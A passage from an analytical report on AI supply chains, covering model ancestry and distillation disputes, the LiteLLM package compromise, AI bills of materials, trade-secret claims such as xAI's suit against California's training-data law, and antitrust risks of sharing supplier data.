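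*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used a slower method that can fill some of these gaps. Trained annotators checked whether individual models derived from others, reading the accompanying paper or code where necessary. Only 7% of downloads were of models that had been through two or more rounds of derivation. Very long chains therefore account for a small share of downloads, and someone with limited time to map the supply chain could start by checking the parents of the most popular models by hand.

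### Why ancestry goes unrecorded

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2. Users spotted references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on the openly available Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

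Cursor had permission to use Moonshot's model. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot described an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, a third company that hosts the model. The dispute was about disclosure, because a business that wanted to know whether its coding assistant was built on a Chinese model had to find out from other users.

Cursor's Lee Robinson played down the base model's contribution. eWeek reports him as saying that it accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) puts it at a quarter of the pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Neither figure measures how much of Kimi's behaviour Composer 2 retained. If the first is right, Cursor used three times as much computing power as the base model needed, but Composer 2 could still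 have inherited a fault from the base. Composer 2.5 uses the same base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and Cursor has not disclosed the data for its further training.

A developer that trains a model by distillation may have a stronger reason not to disclose it. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. None of the three had responded when the news site TechInformed reported the accusation.

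Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its evidence is probably better for some parts of the claim than for others. It can count the exchanges on its own servers, but it cannot watch another company train a model. Its complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service, not distillation itself, which it calls legitimate. It says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, and Fortune (2026) asks where standard industry practice begins.

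If the accusation is correct, some of Claude's habits may have passed into Moonshot's models and from there into Composer 2. But the accusation does not show which of Moonshot's models, if any, learned from Claude. A map could include the link and mark it as disputed, with the accuser's name and the date of the accusation.

### What a test can recover

Ancestry is easiest to test when both models' weights are public. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models with the same design but separate training have almost uncorrelated weights when compared position by position. For two lists of *n* independent random numbers centred on zero, the correlation is typically about 1/√*n*, or 0.00003 for a billion weights, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be very hard to explain by chance. A lightly fine-tuned model has a correlation close to 1 with its base.

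A developer who wants to hide the link between a model and its parent can reorder the network's internal units. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with its parent's until the tester matches the units again. Heavy further training also weakens the resemblance. The comparison is symmetrical, so it cannot show whether both models descend from a third or which came first, though release dates often settle the order.

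A cryptographic hash is simpler but identifies only exact copies. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a matching hash does not show how somebody made the file. An inspector can rebuild ordinary software from its source code and check that the result is identical, but training a model twice does not produce the same weights.

Outsiders can examine only the answers of a closed model. Unusual shared mistakes, like the near-total agreement that Kim and colleagues found between a Google model and one from Writer, are a clue that two models are related. They are weaker evidence of distillation, because chatbot answers are now widespread on the web and a model may imitate Claude even if its developer never opened an account. In Cursor's case, a name revealed the base model, and the company confirmed it. Testing can thus check a declared parent model when the weights are public, but it cannot reliably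 find an undeclared one behind an API.

### When access ends

A company with a base model's weights on its own computers can keep using them if the supplier disappears. A customer of a hosted model has no such stock, so *s* is zero in the formula for a stoppage, and the loss depends on how long the interruption lasts and how fast the customer can switch.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted by Willison, the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not demanded a general shutdown. Anthropic described the shutdown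 as the way to ensure compliance, presumably because it could not tell the nationality of every user, especially those using the models through other companies' apps.

Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The interruption lasted 19 days, although Fortune (2026) reported two weeks and other coverage reported three. It affected all users, including Americans. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so a customer who could switch to one in two days lost two days of service, while a hospital that needed a month to test a replacement would have lost all 19.

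OpenAI's announced plan to end Cursor's access to its models is a commercial example of the risk of depending on another company's models. The Decoder had already noted that Cursor competed with OpenAI and Anthropic while depending on their models. The advance notice gives Cursor time to prepare, and it can use Composer as a partial substitute. But Composer is built on Kimi, so relying on it more would shift Cursor's dependence from an American rival to a Chinese developer.

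Buyers can also put pressure on suppliers, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the label "supply chain risk". American law allows measures against suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage or spying. Such a label can make defence contractors drop a model that still works. A map that records only which suppliers can cut off which customers would not show this pressure.

### The LiteLLM compromise

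LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface, so it often handles the digital keys to several paid services at once. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered releases of LiteLLM, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). The altered code stole keys and other credentials from the computers it ran on. Datadog traces the attack to a campaign that began on 19 March with the compromise of Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. LiteLLM's maintainers used Trivy in their release process and believe the attackers got in through it.

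Many of the people at risk had never chosen to use LiteLLM. Other AI packages, including MLflow and CrewAI, could install it automatically, according to the security company SOCRadar (2026). Deleting the library was not enough, because the attackers might already have the keys, so affected organisations had to replace every key the attackers could have reached.

Mercor, which recruits professionals to train models, confirmed to reporters that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to TechInformed. The attack had therefore spread from a security scanner to a free library, and then to a company that supplies data to AI developers.

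The total number of victims is uncertain. An analysis from August 2026 counted more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 software pipelines, the automated processes that build and release programs. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, treats all of them as affected by the LiteLLM attack, but SOCRadar describes the same numbers as exposure over five days, starting with Trivy. The tampered LiteLLM releases were available for only about 40 minutes, so some of these organisations may never have installed one. Exposure also does not prove that the attackers took anything.

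By the criteria for tampering, LiteLLM had wide reach, high privilege and mixed detectability. The bad releases were discovered within the hour, but the extent of the campaign was not clear until August.

### Where the figure of 12,000 packages comes from

In an opinion article in Business Today, three academics describe a "representative production AI stack" of around 50 projects. It declares about 5,000 direct dependencies, resolves to about 12,000 packages once indirect dependencies are included, and has roughly 400 million lines of code. They say only that the stack was "sourced from GitHub", a site where developers share code, and do not name the study behind the figures.

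The article's figures almost certainly come from Cesarano and Monperrus, who report 48 projects, 4,664 direct dependencies, 11,508 packages and 392 million lines. Every number matches after rounding, and the article illustrates the problem with the same four incidents in the same order.

Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference collection of open-source projects that companies are known to use, covering every stage from gathering data to monitoring a finished system. They did not measure a typical AI product. A company that trains and runs its own models might use much of the collection. The doctor's chatbot calls a hosted model, so its maker would need far less, although the model's provider has a large collection of its own.

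Business Today also applies the number to a system that looks for lung nodules in chest scans, saying that its supply chain contains "the same approximately 11,500 packages". A hospital system is unlikely to have exactly as many packages as a general collection of tools, so the figure is best read as an illustration of scale. It does support the point that the people building a large system did not choose most of its packages, as with LiteLLM. A developer who wants the number for a particular product can use a package manager to list its packages.

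### A hub and a tester in common

Most open models reach their users through Hugging Face, so an attacker can reach many people through the site without breaking into it. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers reported in February 2024 that about a hundred models there could run harmful code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. If the site went down, people with copies of models could keep using them, but programs that download a model each time they start would fail.

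Nvidia, which designs most AI accelerators, has bought Hugging Face, so two suppliers that looked independent on a supply-chain map now have one owner. Nvidia could learn which models people download, including models made to run on its competitors' chips, and could favour its own hardware in how the site presents them. It is unclear whether it will do either. Its leverage is limited because the models are easy to copy elsewhere, but it now holds the parent tags, model cards and download counts behind the family trees.

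AI developers also share the firms that test their models. Irregular, an outside testing firm, was involved in both Meta's and Google's test incidents in 2026. Such a firm may have early access to several unreleased models, which gives it high privilege by the earlier criteria. A mistake in its test environment can affect several customers, and a danger its tests miss may go unnoticed at all of them. If two developers each report an outside safety test, but the same people ran both with the same tools, the developers have less protection than it seems. Safety reports would be more useful for mapping the supply chain if they always named the tester.

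### A parts list for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Several bodies are extending the idea to AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published recommended contents for an AI version on 12 May, jointly with the American agency CISA and its counterparts in the other member countries. The 50 entries are in seven groups, which cover the list itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entries for a model include its name, version, producer, licence and hash. Those for a dataset include where the data came from, how it was collected and labelled, and how sensitive it is.

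A list in this form would fill several fields of the map record, mainly the producer, the exact item and the dates. It has no entries for quantities, substitutes or switching time, so it is more useful for tracing a compromised component than for planning against a shortage. It also gives little space to ancestry. The models that a fine-tuned or distilled model was made from go under "model description", along with the model's abilities and limitations, where a program would have trouble finding them.

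In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) propose a shorter list with a separate field for a model's ancestry. Friedman ran CISA's work on software bills of materials until 2025. Friedman and Leiserson also want suppliers to state what they do not know, such as where a dataset came from. A blank ancestry field could mean that the model has no parent, that the supplier does not know the parent, or that the supplier prefers not to name it, and these call for different responses.

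Even a complete list of components would not show how a model behaves. A reader can inspect the code of an ordinary library, but a model's weights are billions of numbers whose effect appears only when the model runs. Behaviour also depends on things outside the list, such as the documents a chatbot looks up, the other programs it calls, and unannounced changes to a hosted model it uses. In the lung-scan example in Business Today, one number in a settings file controls how suspicious a nodule must be before the system flags it. Raising that number makes the system miss cancers, even though every component stays the same.

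The two common standards for software lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now describe models and datasets, and several companies sell tools that produce such records. But Friedman and Leiserson called practical use "nascent" in June 2026, and they know of only a few large contractors that claim to keep these lists internally. The G7 entries are voluntary, and in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, Friedman said many of the groups were "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations. In July, CISA and its partners published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which deals with software in general. Developers of the most widely used models tend to treat training data and model ancestry as trade secrets, so the most informative fields would often be empty for those models.

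Friedman and Leiserson therefore suggest that governments and large buyers first require only that suppliers know what is in their products and can answer questions about it. The payment card industry already requires companies that handle card data to keep an inventory of software components. Customers would have to trust the supplier's word, but on the day of the LiteLLM attack, a supplier with such an inventory could have told them within minutes whether its product contained LiteLLM. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group adds that a list of components protects nobody unless it feeds into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. The inventory needs to include those tools too, since Trivy was itself a vulnerability scanner.

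## Why do companies and governments withhold the information?

Companies that withhold information about their supply chains usually say that it is a trade secret, that a confidentiality clause covers it, or that publishing it would help attackers. Governments give similar reasons for not publishing what companies report to them. Each reason is valid for only some kinds of information, and a company or government can use any of them to hide a wish to avoid criticism.

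### The test for a trade secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. It must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The American Defend Trade Secrets Act, also from 2016, sets very similar conditions: the owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the information, and it must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

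Both tests apply to individual pieces of information. A company can mark a whole supply contract "confidential", but the contract may include a name already known throughout the industry as well as a price known only to the parties.

| Information | In favour of protection | Against it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's name | A rival could approach a little-known supplier | Announcements and analysts often reveal it | Usually weak |
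| A current contract price | Other customers could demand the same terms | It loses value as the contract ages | Strong |
| A factory's monthly output | Rivals could work out its spare capacity | Some makers publish it, and outsiders estimate it | Depends on detail and age |
| A list of training datasets | Rivals could obtain the same data | Many developers use the same datasets | Strong for unusual datasets, weak for common ones |

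Information can remain a trade secret even if outsiders can estimate it. Analysts can guess how full TSMC's factories are, but the exact output of one line for one customer could still be worth a lot to a competitor. A supplier's name can also be a trade secret. Few people in the industry would learn anything from hearing that Nvidia buys memory from SK hynix, but a small firm that has found an unusually good source of medical data has reason to hide it.

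The list of datasets is the hardest of the four to judge. Naming Common Crawl reveals almost nothing, since most developers say they use it. But American courts have accepted that a new combination of public information can be a trade secret, so a complete list might qualify even if every entry is public. The proportions in which a developer mixes its data are probably worth more to a rival than the names.

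A government may be able to order a company to publish information even if it qualifies as a trade secret. The EU directive leaves in place any rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets in the public interest. In the United States, the Constitution may require the government to compensate companies for trade secrets it takes, and one developer is now making this argument in court.

### xAI's case against California

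SpaceXAI, then called xAI, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 to stop AB 2013, the state's law on disclosing training data. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets. It gives the example of a model trained on legal texts. Every developer would think of the courts' websites, but one that also used less obvious sources might get a better model, and a rival that learned of those sources could quickly start using them too. xAI adds that it makes employees sign confidentiality terms and limits their access to datasets by role and time.

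It bases three constitutional objections on this. The first is that the law takes private property without compensation, because owning a secret is little more than being able to keep others out, which publication makes impossible. The second is that California is forcing the company to speak. The third is that the law is too vague, since it does not define "dataset" or explain how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

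On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI's property claim failed because the company had described the industry rather than itself. xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

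Courts can take evidence confidentially, so asking a company to describe a secret in order to protect it is less unfair than it might seem. xAI's own motion cites an order that protected training data in a copyright case against OpenAI. The order supports xAI's argument less than xAI suggests, because the data that opposing lawyers inspect in a lawsuit is far more detailed than a summary on a website.

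The company came closer to winning on free speech. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, roughly speech that informs people about a product they might buy. Under the test he applied, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point once both sides had produced more evidence. He was less receptive to the claim that the law is vague, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

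xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported, and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. California did not have an easy hearing either. One judge asked its lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had not ruled by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force, and the proceedings before Judge Bernal are on hold.

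The appeal decides only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling on compelled speech could undo other American transparency laws. Such a ruling would do the most damage to a map that depends on public disclosure. Judge Bernal distinguished a duty to inform the public from a duty to report to the government, so confidential reporting might survive even if California loses.

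Future laws may be easier to defend against the property claim than AB 2013. xAI relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data in which the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. But the Court found no taking where Monsanto had submitted data knowing that the regulator could later publish it. A developer that releases a model next year will know the disclosure rules in advance, whereas AB 2013 also covers models released more than two years before California passed it.

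Nobody has yet tested in court whether a state can make a developer name a particular dataset. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic comply with the California law that xAI calls ruinous. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it has its own interest in disclosure. The two companies comply by naming broad categories of data, which hardly threatens a trade secret. xAI published a similar summary the day after it sued. California has neither promised to accept that summary nor demanded a more detailed one.

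### When a contract forbids disclosure

Contracts can prevent a company from naming its suppliers even when it is willing to. Supply contracts commonly forbid both sides to reveal the terms without the other's written consent, and some forbid them to reveal that the contract exists. These duties often continue for years after the contract ends. A developer with 30 suppliers might need 30 consents to publish a complete list, and any supplier could refuse because its other customers would ask for the same treatment.

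Information is harder to get when it has to pass through more companies. If a hospital asks the maker of its chatbot who labelled the training data, the maker has to ask the developer of the base model. The developer may know but have promised the labelling firm confidentiality, and the labelling firm may have promised its own subcontractors the same. The hospital may then get no answer even if none of these companies is hiding anything discreditable.

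Confidentiality clauses usually make an exception for disclosure that the law requires. A legal duty can therefore free a company to disclose what it could not share voluntarily, which is a strong argument against relying on voluntary maps. But the duty has to cover the specific information that the map needs. The EU's template for training data lets a developer say only that it has licences, so a developer that has agreed to keep its licensors secret can comply without naming them or asking their permission.

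In a 2025 talk, Sarah Cen said that confidentiality clauses already hid many of the relationships her team wanted to map. The team had used only public sources, partly to find these gaps so that governments could target them with disclosure rules. She also said that a company's press release, its filing with the American financial regulator and a news article can all give different information about the same deal.

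The documents differ because each has its own readers and risks. Companies write press releases to impress customers and investors. A false statement in a filing can bring legal trouble, so companies tend to report money precisely there and leave out whatever the rules allow. A reporter may print a name or figure that neither party would confirm. For example, SK hynix's accounts gave the exact sales to its largest customer without naming it, while the trade press supplied the name without proof. A mapmaker can learn more from reading both than from relying on either, and should record the source of each fact.

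These differences also weaken some claims to secrecy. If one party has announced a deal, the other can hardly claim that the deal's existence is secret, although the price and quantities may be. A confidentiality clause can still stop the second party from confirming the deal.

### Would a map help attackers?

A public list of sole suppliers, sites and components could also help saboteurs, thieves and hostile states. How much depends on the field and on what they already know.

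Intelligence services already know a good deal about the supply chain. Newspapers have reported for years that the industry depends on ASML, TSMC and Ajinomoto. An intelligence service can also find data centres the way Epoch AI does, with better satellite images, and can buy the research that SemiAnalysis sells. Publication would be more helpful to a lone saboteur or a small criminal group, who would otherwise have to gather the information themselves.

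Suppliers' names and rough locations do not show which attack would do the most damage. Suppose two plants are each the only source of some part, and each would take 12 months to recover from an attack. The first plant's customers hold ten months of stock and the second's hold one. By the formula for a stoppage (recovery time minus stock), customers would lose 2 months of output after an attack on the first plant and 11 after an attack on the second. A saboteur could identify the more damaging target from a list of sole suppliers only if the list also included customers' stock.

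In Simchi-Levi and colleagues' model, applied to Ford's data, someone who picked a supplier site at random would hit one whose failure causes a very high loss about once in eleven attempts, while someone with the finished ranking would hit one every time. But planners need the same figures used to produce that ranking (stock, recovery time and available substitutes) to prevent shortages.

The evidence on software lists is more mixed. LAION's public list of image links let attackers look for expired domains to buy. Hiding the list would have removed this vulnerability, but so would publishing a hash of each image. The attackers behind the LiteLLM compromise did not need a confidential list, because they worked through open-source tools whose users and dependencies anyone can look up.

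An inventory of the software on one hospital's computers is more sensitive than a list of a product's components. With exact version numbers, an attacker could match the hospital's software to known flaws without first probing its network and risking detection. The hospital and its suppliers need that inventory, but the public has little use for it.

Defenders lose a lot when even the basic lists are missing, as they were for the models trained on LAION-5B and for many of the chips in the American survey. A defender has to find every weak supplier, while an attacker needs only one, and a small firm cannot send investigators into its suppliers' factories. These cases suggest that secrecy about names and ancestry hurts defenders more than attackers, though they do not show how often publication leads to an attack.

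Harmless facts can become sensitive in combination. A permit might show that a data centre's back-up generators cover only half its demand, a power company's map might show that the site has a single grid connection, and a news report might reveal that one AI developer does most of its training there. Together, these facts show an attacker how to stop that developer's work. A regulator should therefore review a record as a whole before releasing it. But almost any fact could be part of some dangerous combination, so anyone who objects to publishing a field should have to name the combination and show that this field is the only part attackers don't already have.

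### The EU's secret database of data centres

The EU already collects some of the data a map needs but publishes only totals for each country. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts must report to a European database, according to White & Case's *Data centres and energy consumption*. The Journal, an Irish news site, lists energy consumption, power utilisation, water use and renewable energy among the figures the centres report.

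The European Commission and national governments withhold information on individual data centres because a clause in a 2024 regulation requires them to keep all of it confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, April 2026) reported that the clause came from Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Both had asked during the consultation for the same new article to be added to the regulation. *Copy, paste, govern*, by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that wants the data published, prints Microsoft's text beside the final regulation, and the passages are nearly identical.

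The Commission rejected the accusation of word-for-word copying (AFP, *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*, 2026). On 19 May, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful and asked the Commission to remove it (Joyner and Schmidt, *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, 2026). A week later, *MEPs accuse EU of copy-pasting Microsoft lobbying into data centre law* (Pacheco, 2026) reported that members were pressing for site-level publication in the Commission's upcoming rules.

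The legal argument is about the public's right to environmental information. EU law lets authorities withhold such information to protect legitimate business interests, but generally requires them to weigh those interests against the public's in each case. A clause that covers every figure from every data centre appears to leave no room for this weighing. Business secrets have even less protection when the information is about emissions, which would include exhaust from diesel generators but might not include electricity or water use.

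The matching text is good evidence of who shaped the clause, but a lobbyist's proposal can still be right, so the clause should be judged by the effects of publication. Operators have the strongest case for withholding power utilisation, which could show a competitor how busy a site is and perhaps how much capacity its owner has left to sell. Competitors would learn much less from an annual figure published a year late. Total water use would be of little help to a competitor or a saboteur. The people most likely to act on it are neighbours in a dry region, some of whom would object to the data centre.

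Site-level figures would also make the public map more complete. Epoch AI is likely to miss data centres below a certain size, and the EU's threshold is 200 times lower than that, so the database would include European sites that are hard for outsiders to find. It would show their location and power use, but not who their tenants were or what the tenants were running.

### How a regulator could judge a claim

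The owner of information has a fair claim to keep it secret if a rival would use it to copy a method or a thief would use it to break in. If the expected harm is that customers, neighbours or voters will dislike what they learn, secrecy mainly protects the company from their judgement. Cursor's silence about Kimi looks closer to the second case, because the name of an openly available model gave competitors little they could not already use.

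Companies will rarely admit to the second motive, and many cases involve both. A regulator could still separate them fairly well by asking a company that wants to withhold a field to answer five questions:

- Who could use this information, and to do what? The answer should concern the company's own case, as Judge Bernal required of xAI, and the company could give it in confidence.
- Could that person already get it, and at what cost?
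- Would a delay, a range or a total remove the danger?
- Who needs the information to protect themselves, and would a private warning serve them as well?
- When will the secrecy end?

A company withholding the current price it pays for memory chips would pass the first two questions, and the price could become public some years after the contract ends. A plant withholding its stock level would also pass, but it could share the figure privately with its customers, who are the main people protected by knowing it. A developer hiding its use of Common Crawl would fail the second question. A data centre operator withholding its water use would probably fail the first, unless it could show how a competitor or an attacker would use an annual total.

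Information tends to stay secret after the reasons for withholding it have lapsed, because officials can expect blame for releasing something harmful, while hardly anyone notices a record that stayed closed too long. If confidentiality had an expiry date, the company would have to justify it again, and the regulator could publish the information if the company didn't.

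## Could disclosure help suppliers collude?

Trade-secret law protects a company's information from its rivals, but competition authorities also worry about information that rivals willingly share, because it can help them keep supply short and prices high. If the HBM output and allocation figures missing from public maps were published, for example, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could use them to collude.

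### Why a few firms can manage it

Suppose three firms hold back output to raise the price. Each could earn more by quietly selling extra at the high price, so the arrangement lasts only if the others would notice and respond, for instance by raising their own output until the price falls. They can use output figures to detect cheating and customer lists to help identify the cheater.

A textbook model shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose *n* equal firms share a fixed profit each quarter. A cheat takes all of it until the others notice, *L* quarters later, and from then on competition leaves everyone with nothing. If a dollar next quarter is worth δ dollars today, cheating does not pay as long as

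δ^*L* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

With a quarterly discount factor (δ) of 0.97, three firms can keep the price high even if they take 13 quarters to notice that one of them is undercutting the others, whereas ten firms have to notice within three. The model overstates the gain from cheating, because no memory maker has the factories to serve the whole market at once. But it shows why year-old figures could be harmless in a market of ten firms and still help a cartel of three.

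According to the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can also use shared information to signal what it would like its rivals to do, and a group that is already colluding can use it to spot a newcomer early and target it.

### Price-fixing in memory chips

Memory chip makers have colluded before. In the 2000s, four companies pleaded guilty to fixing the price of DRAM chips after an American investigation. Samsung was fined $300 million, Hynix (now SK hynix) $185 million, Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million, according to SlashGear's *Two Companies Make Most Of The Memory Chips Inside Of Our Devices* (2026). Micron also took part but avoided prosecution by cooperating.

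Later accusations were harder to prove. James (2026), in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*, notes that federal courts have twice declined to infer an agreement from the companies' parallel production cuts. American law allows competitors to make similar moves, even while watching each other, if each decides alone.

In June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses brought a new suit accusing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of restricting the supply of ordinary DRAM while its price rose by 697% in 18 months. This suit has got further, as Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss it on 14 November. Infobae's *Una jueza dejó avanzar la demanda contra Samsung, SK Hynix y Micron* (2026) stresses that she did not decide whether the companies had colluded.

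LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) describes the judge's reasons, which are useful for judging what a public map might add. She did not think the shift to HBM was suspicious by itself, because HBM was more profitable. She gave more weight to the claim that all three companies began asking customers nearly identical vetting questions in January 2026. The companies' public statements to investors did not help the plaintiffs. She also declined to rely on meetings at trade conferences, because an earlier ruling gives such meetings little weight unless plaintiffs can identify what the companies told each other there.

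The alleged coordination did not require a public map. SK hynix and Micron publicly announced production cuts three weeks apart in late 2022, and Samsung announced its own about four and a half months later. A map would do more to help suppliers coordinate if it included what companies do not announce, such as each plant's current output or the customers it has promised to supply.

### What companies may tell each other

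Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and looser forms of coordination that restrict competition. The European Commission's guidelines list capacity, production, customers and market shares as potentially sensitive information, and most of these would appear in a complete supply-chain map. Authorities have treated exchanges of information about current or future production capacity as unlawful without having to prove any effect on prices.

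Suppliers can collude illegally even if only one of them discloses its plans. If Samsung sent SK hynix its expansion plans, the law would presume that SK hynix took them into account unless it publicly objected or told the authorities. Sending the plans through a trade association or research firm would not make the exchange legal, and the intermediary could also be liable if it knowingly helped. A mapmaker should therefore never collect confidential plans from competing suppliers and share them among those suppliers. Where a law requires companies to report information, they may exchange only what it requires.

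The rules are less strict about information that passes between a supplier and its customer. SK hynix can generally tell Nvidia how much memory it has in stock if Nvidia needs this to plan its orders.

American companies currently have less guidance. For decades, official statements on health care described "safety zones" for exchanging information, and companies in other industries also used them as a guide. An exchange of prices or costs was normally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five firms contributed, and none accounted for more than 25% of any figure. An exchange among memory makers would have failed this test, because there are only three big ones and each had more than 25% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

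The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew those statements in 2023 and their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments by April 2026 on a replacement, but in October Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* still described new guidance as under consideration. Companies that want more certainty can again ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan, according to *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026).

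Sharing security warnings carries less antitrust risk. In a 2014 statement, the two American antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. On this basis, AI developers could probably warn one another about a tampered library such as LiteLLM, but the statement does not cover sharing plans for production or prices. Mondaq also reports that current and former officials doubt AI companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety.

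### A data service for meat producers

The clearest recent example of the American approach comes from the chicken, pork and turkey industries. Agri Stats, a data company, collected figures on prices, output and costs from meat processors' accounting systems, standardized them and sent detailed reports back to the processors. The Justice Department said that Agri Stats and the processors refused to give the same information to restaurants and grocery stores. The department called this "a significant red flag" because the companies shared the data with their closest competitors but thought it too sensitive for the rest of the market.

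Agri Stats denied doing harm and argued that nobody had shown a market-wide rise in prices or fall in output. The case settled before trial, so no court decided who was right. A court approved the settlement in September 2026 (Clough, 2026, *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*). Under its terms, the company must stop reporting sales prices and may not report production, costs or labour for individual companies or plants. It must also make most of its remaining reports available to buyers on fair terms.

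The ban on plant-level figures complicates supply-chain mapping because shortage planners need them. The settlement binds only Agri Stats, but it suggests that American authorities would object if competing chipmakers shared such figures through a private service.

### When everyone can see the figures

Publishing supply data can raise prices even when a public body does it and buyers see the same figures as sellers. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that buyers would bargain harder. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, and concluded that publication had probably helped the sellers coordinate.

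That is only one case, and a supply-chain map does not need current prices. But the case shows that a public body cannot assume its publications are harmless just because everyone can read them.

Companies also need to be careful with their own announcements. The European Commission considers petrol stations' price signs useful to drivers, even though rivals can read them. An announcement of future plans is more suspicious if it does not commit the company to anything its customers can rely on. By this reasoning, a memory maker can announce that a plant will open next year, but should not announce that it will delay the plant if its rivals delay theirs.

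Buyers have a lot to gain from disclosure. According to the complaint, Samsung and SK hynix refused to give major customers long-term contracts for ordinary DRAM. A laptop maker in that position cannot tell whether memory is scarce or someone is holding it back, and figures on how fully the plants were running would help it find out. A potential new supplier would also want evidence that a shortage will last before building a memory factory, which SlashGear estimates costs $15 billion to $20 billion. And a competition authority that saw idle production lines while prices were at a record high would know where to start investigating.

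These benefits are likely to matter more as the industry matures. The OECD notes that the risk of collusion may rise as some layers of AI infrastructure become standard products, particularly where few companies dominate.

### What only an authority could find out

Competition authorities can compel companies to hand over contracts that journalists would not see. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff report a year later covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google.

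The public already knew about the main investments. The report added details about what the investors got in return, including rights to be consulted and, in some cases, a degree of control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies also received technical and business information that outsiders could not get. Because they develop AI models themselves, this information was reaching possible rivals. Suppliers and customers often have good reasons to share such information, but the arrangement weakens the claim that secrecy keeps it from competitors.

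The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI under its merger rules and decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. A map built from news reports cannot show this difference, because it would include an investment link in either case.

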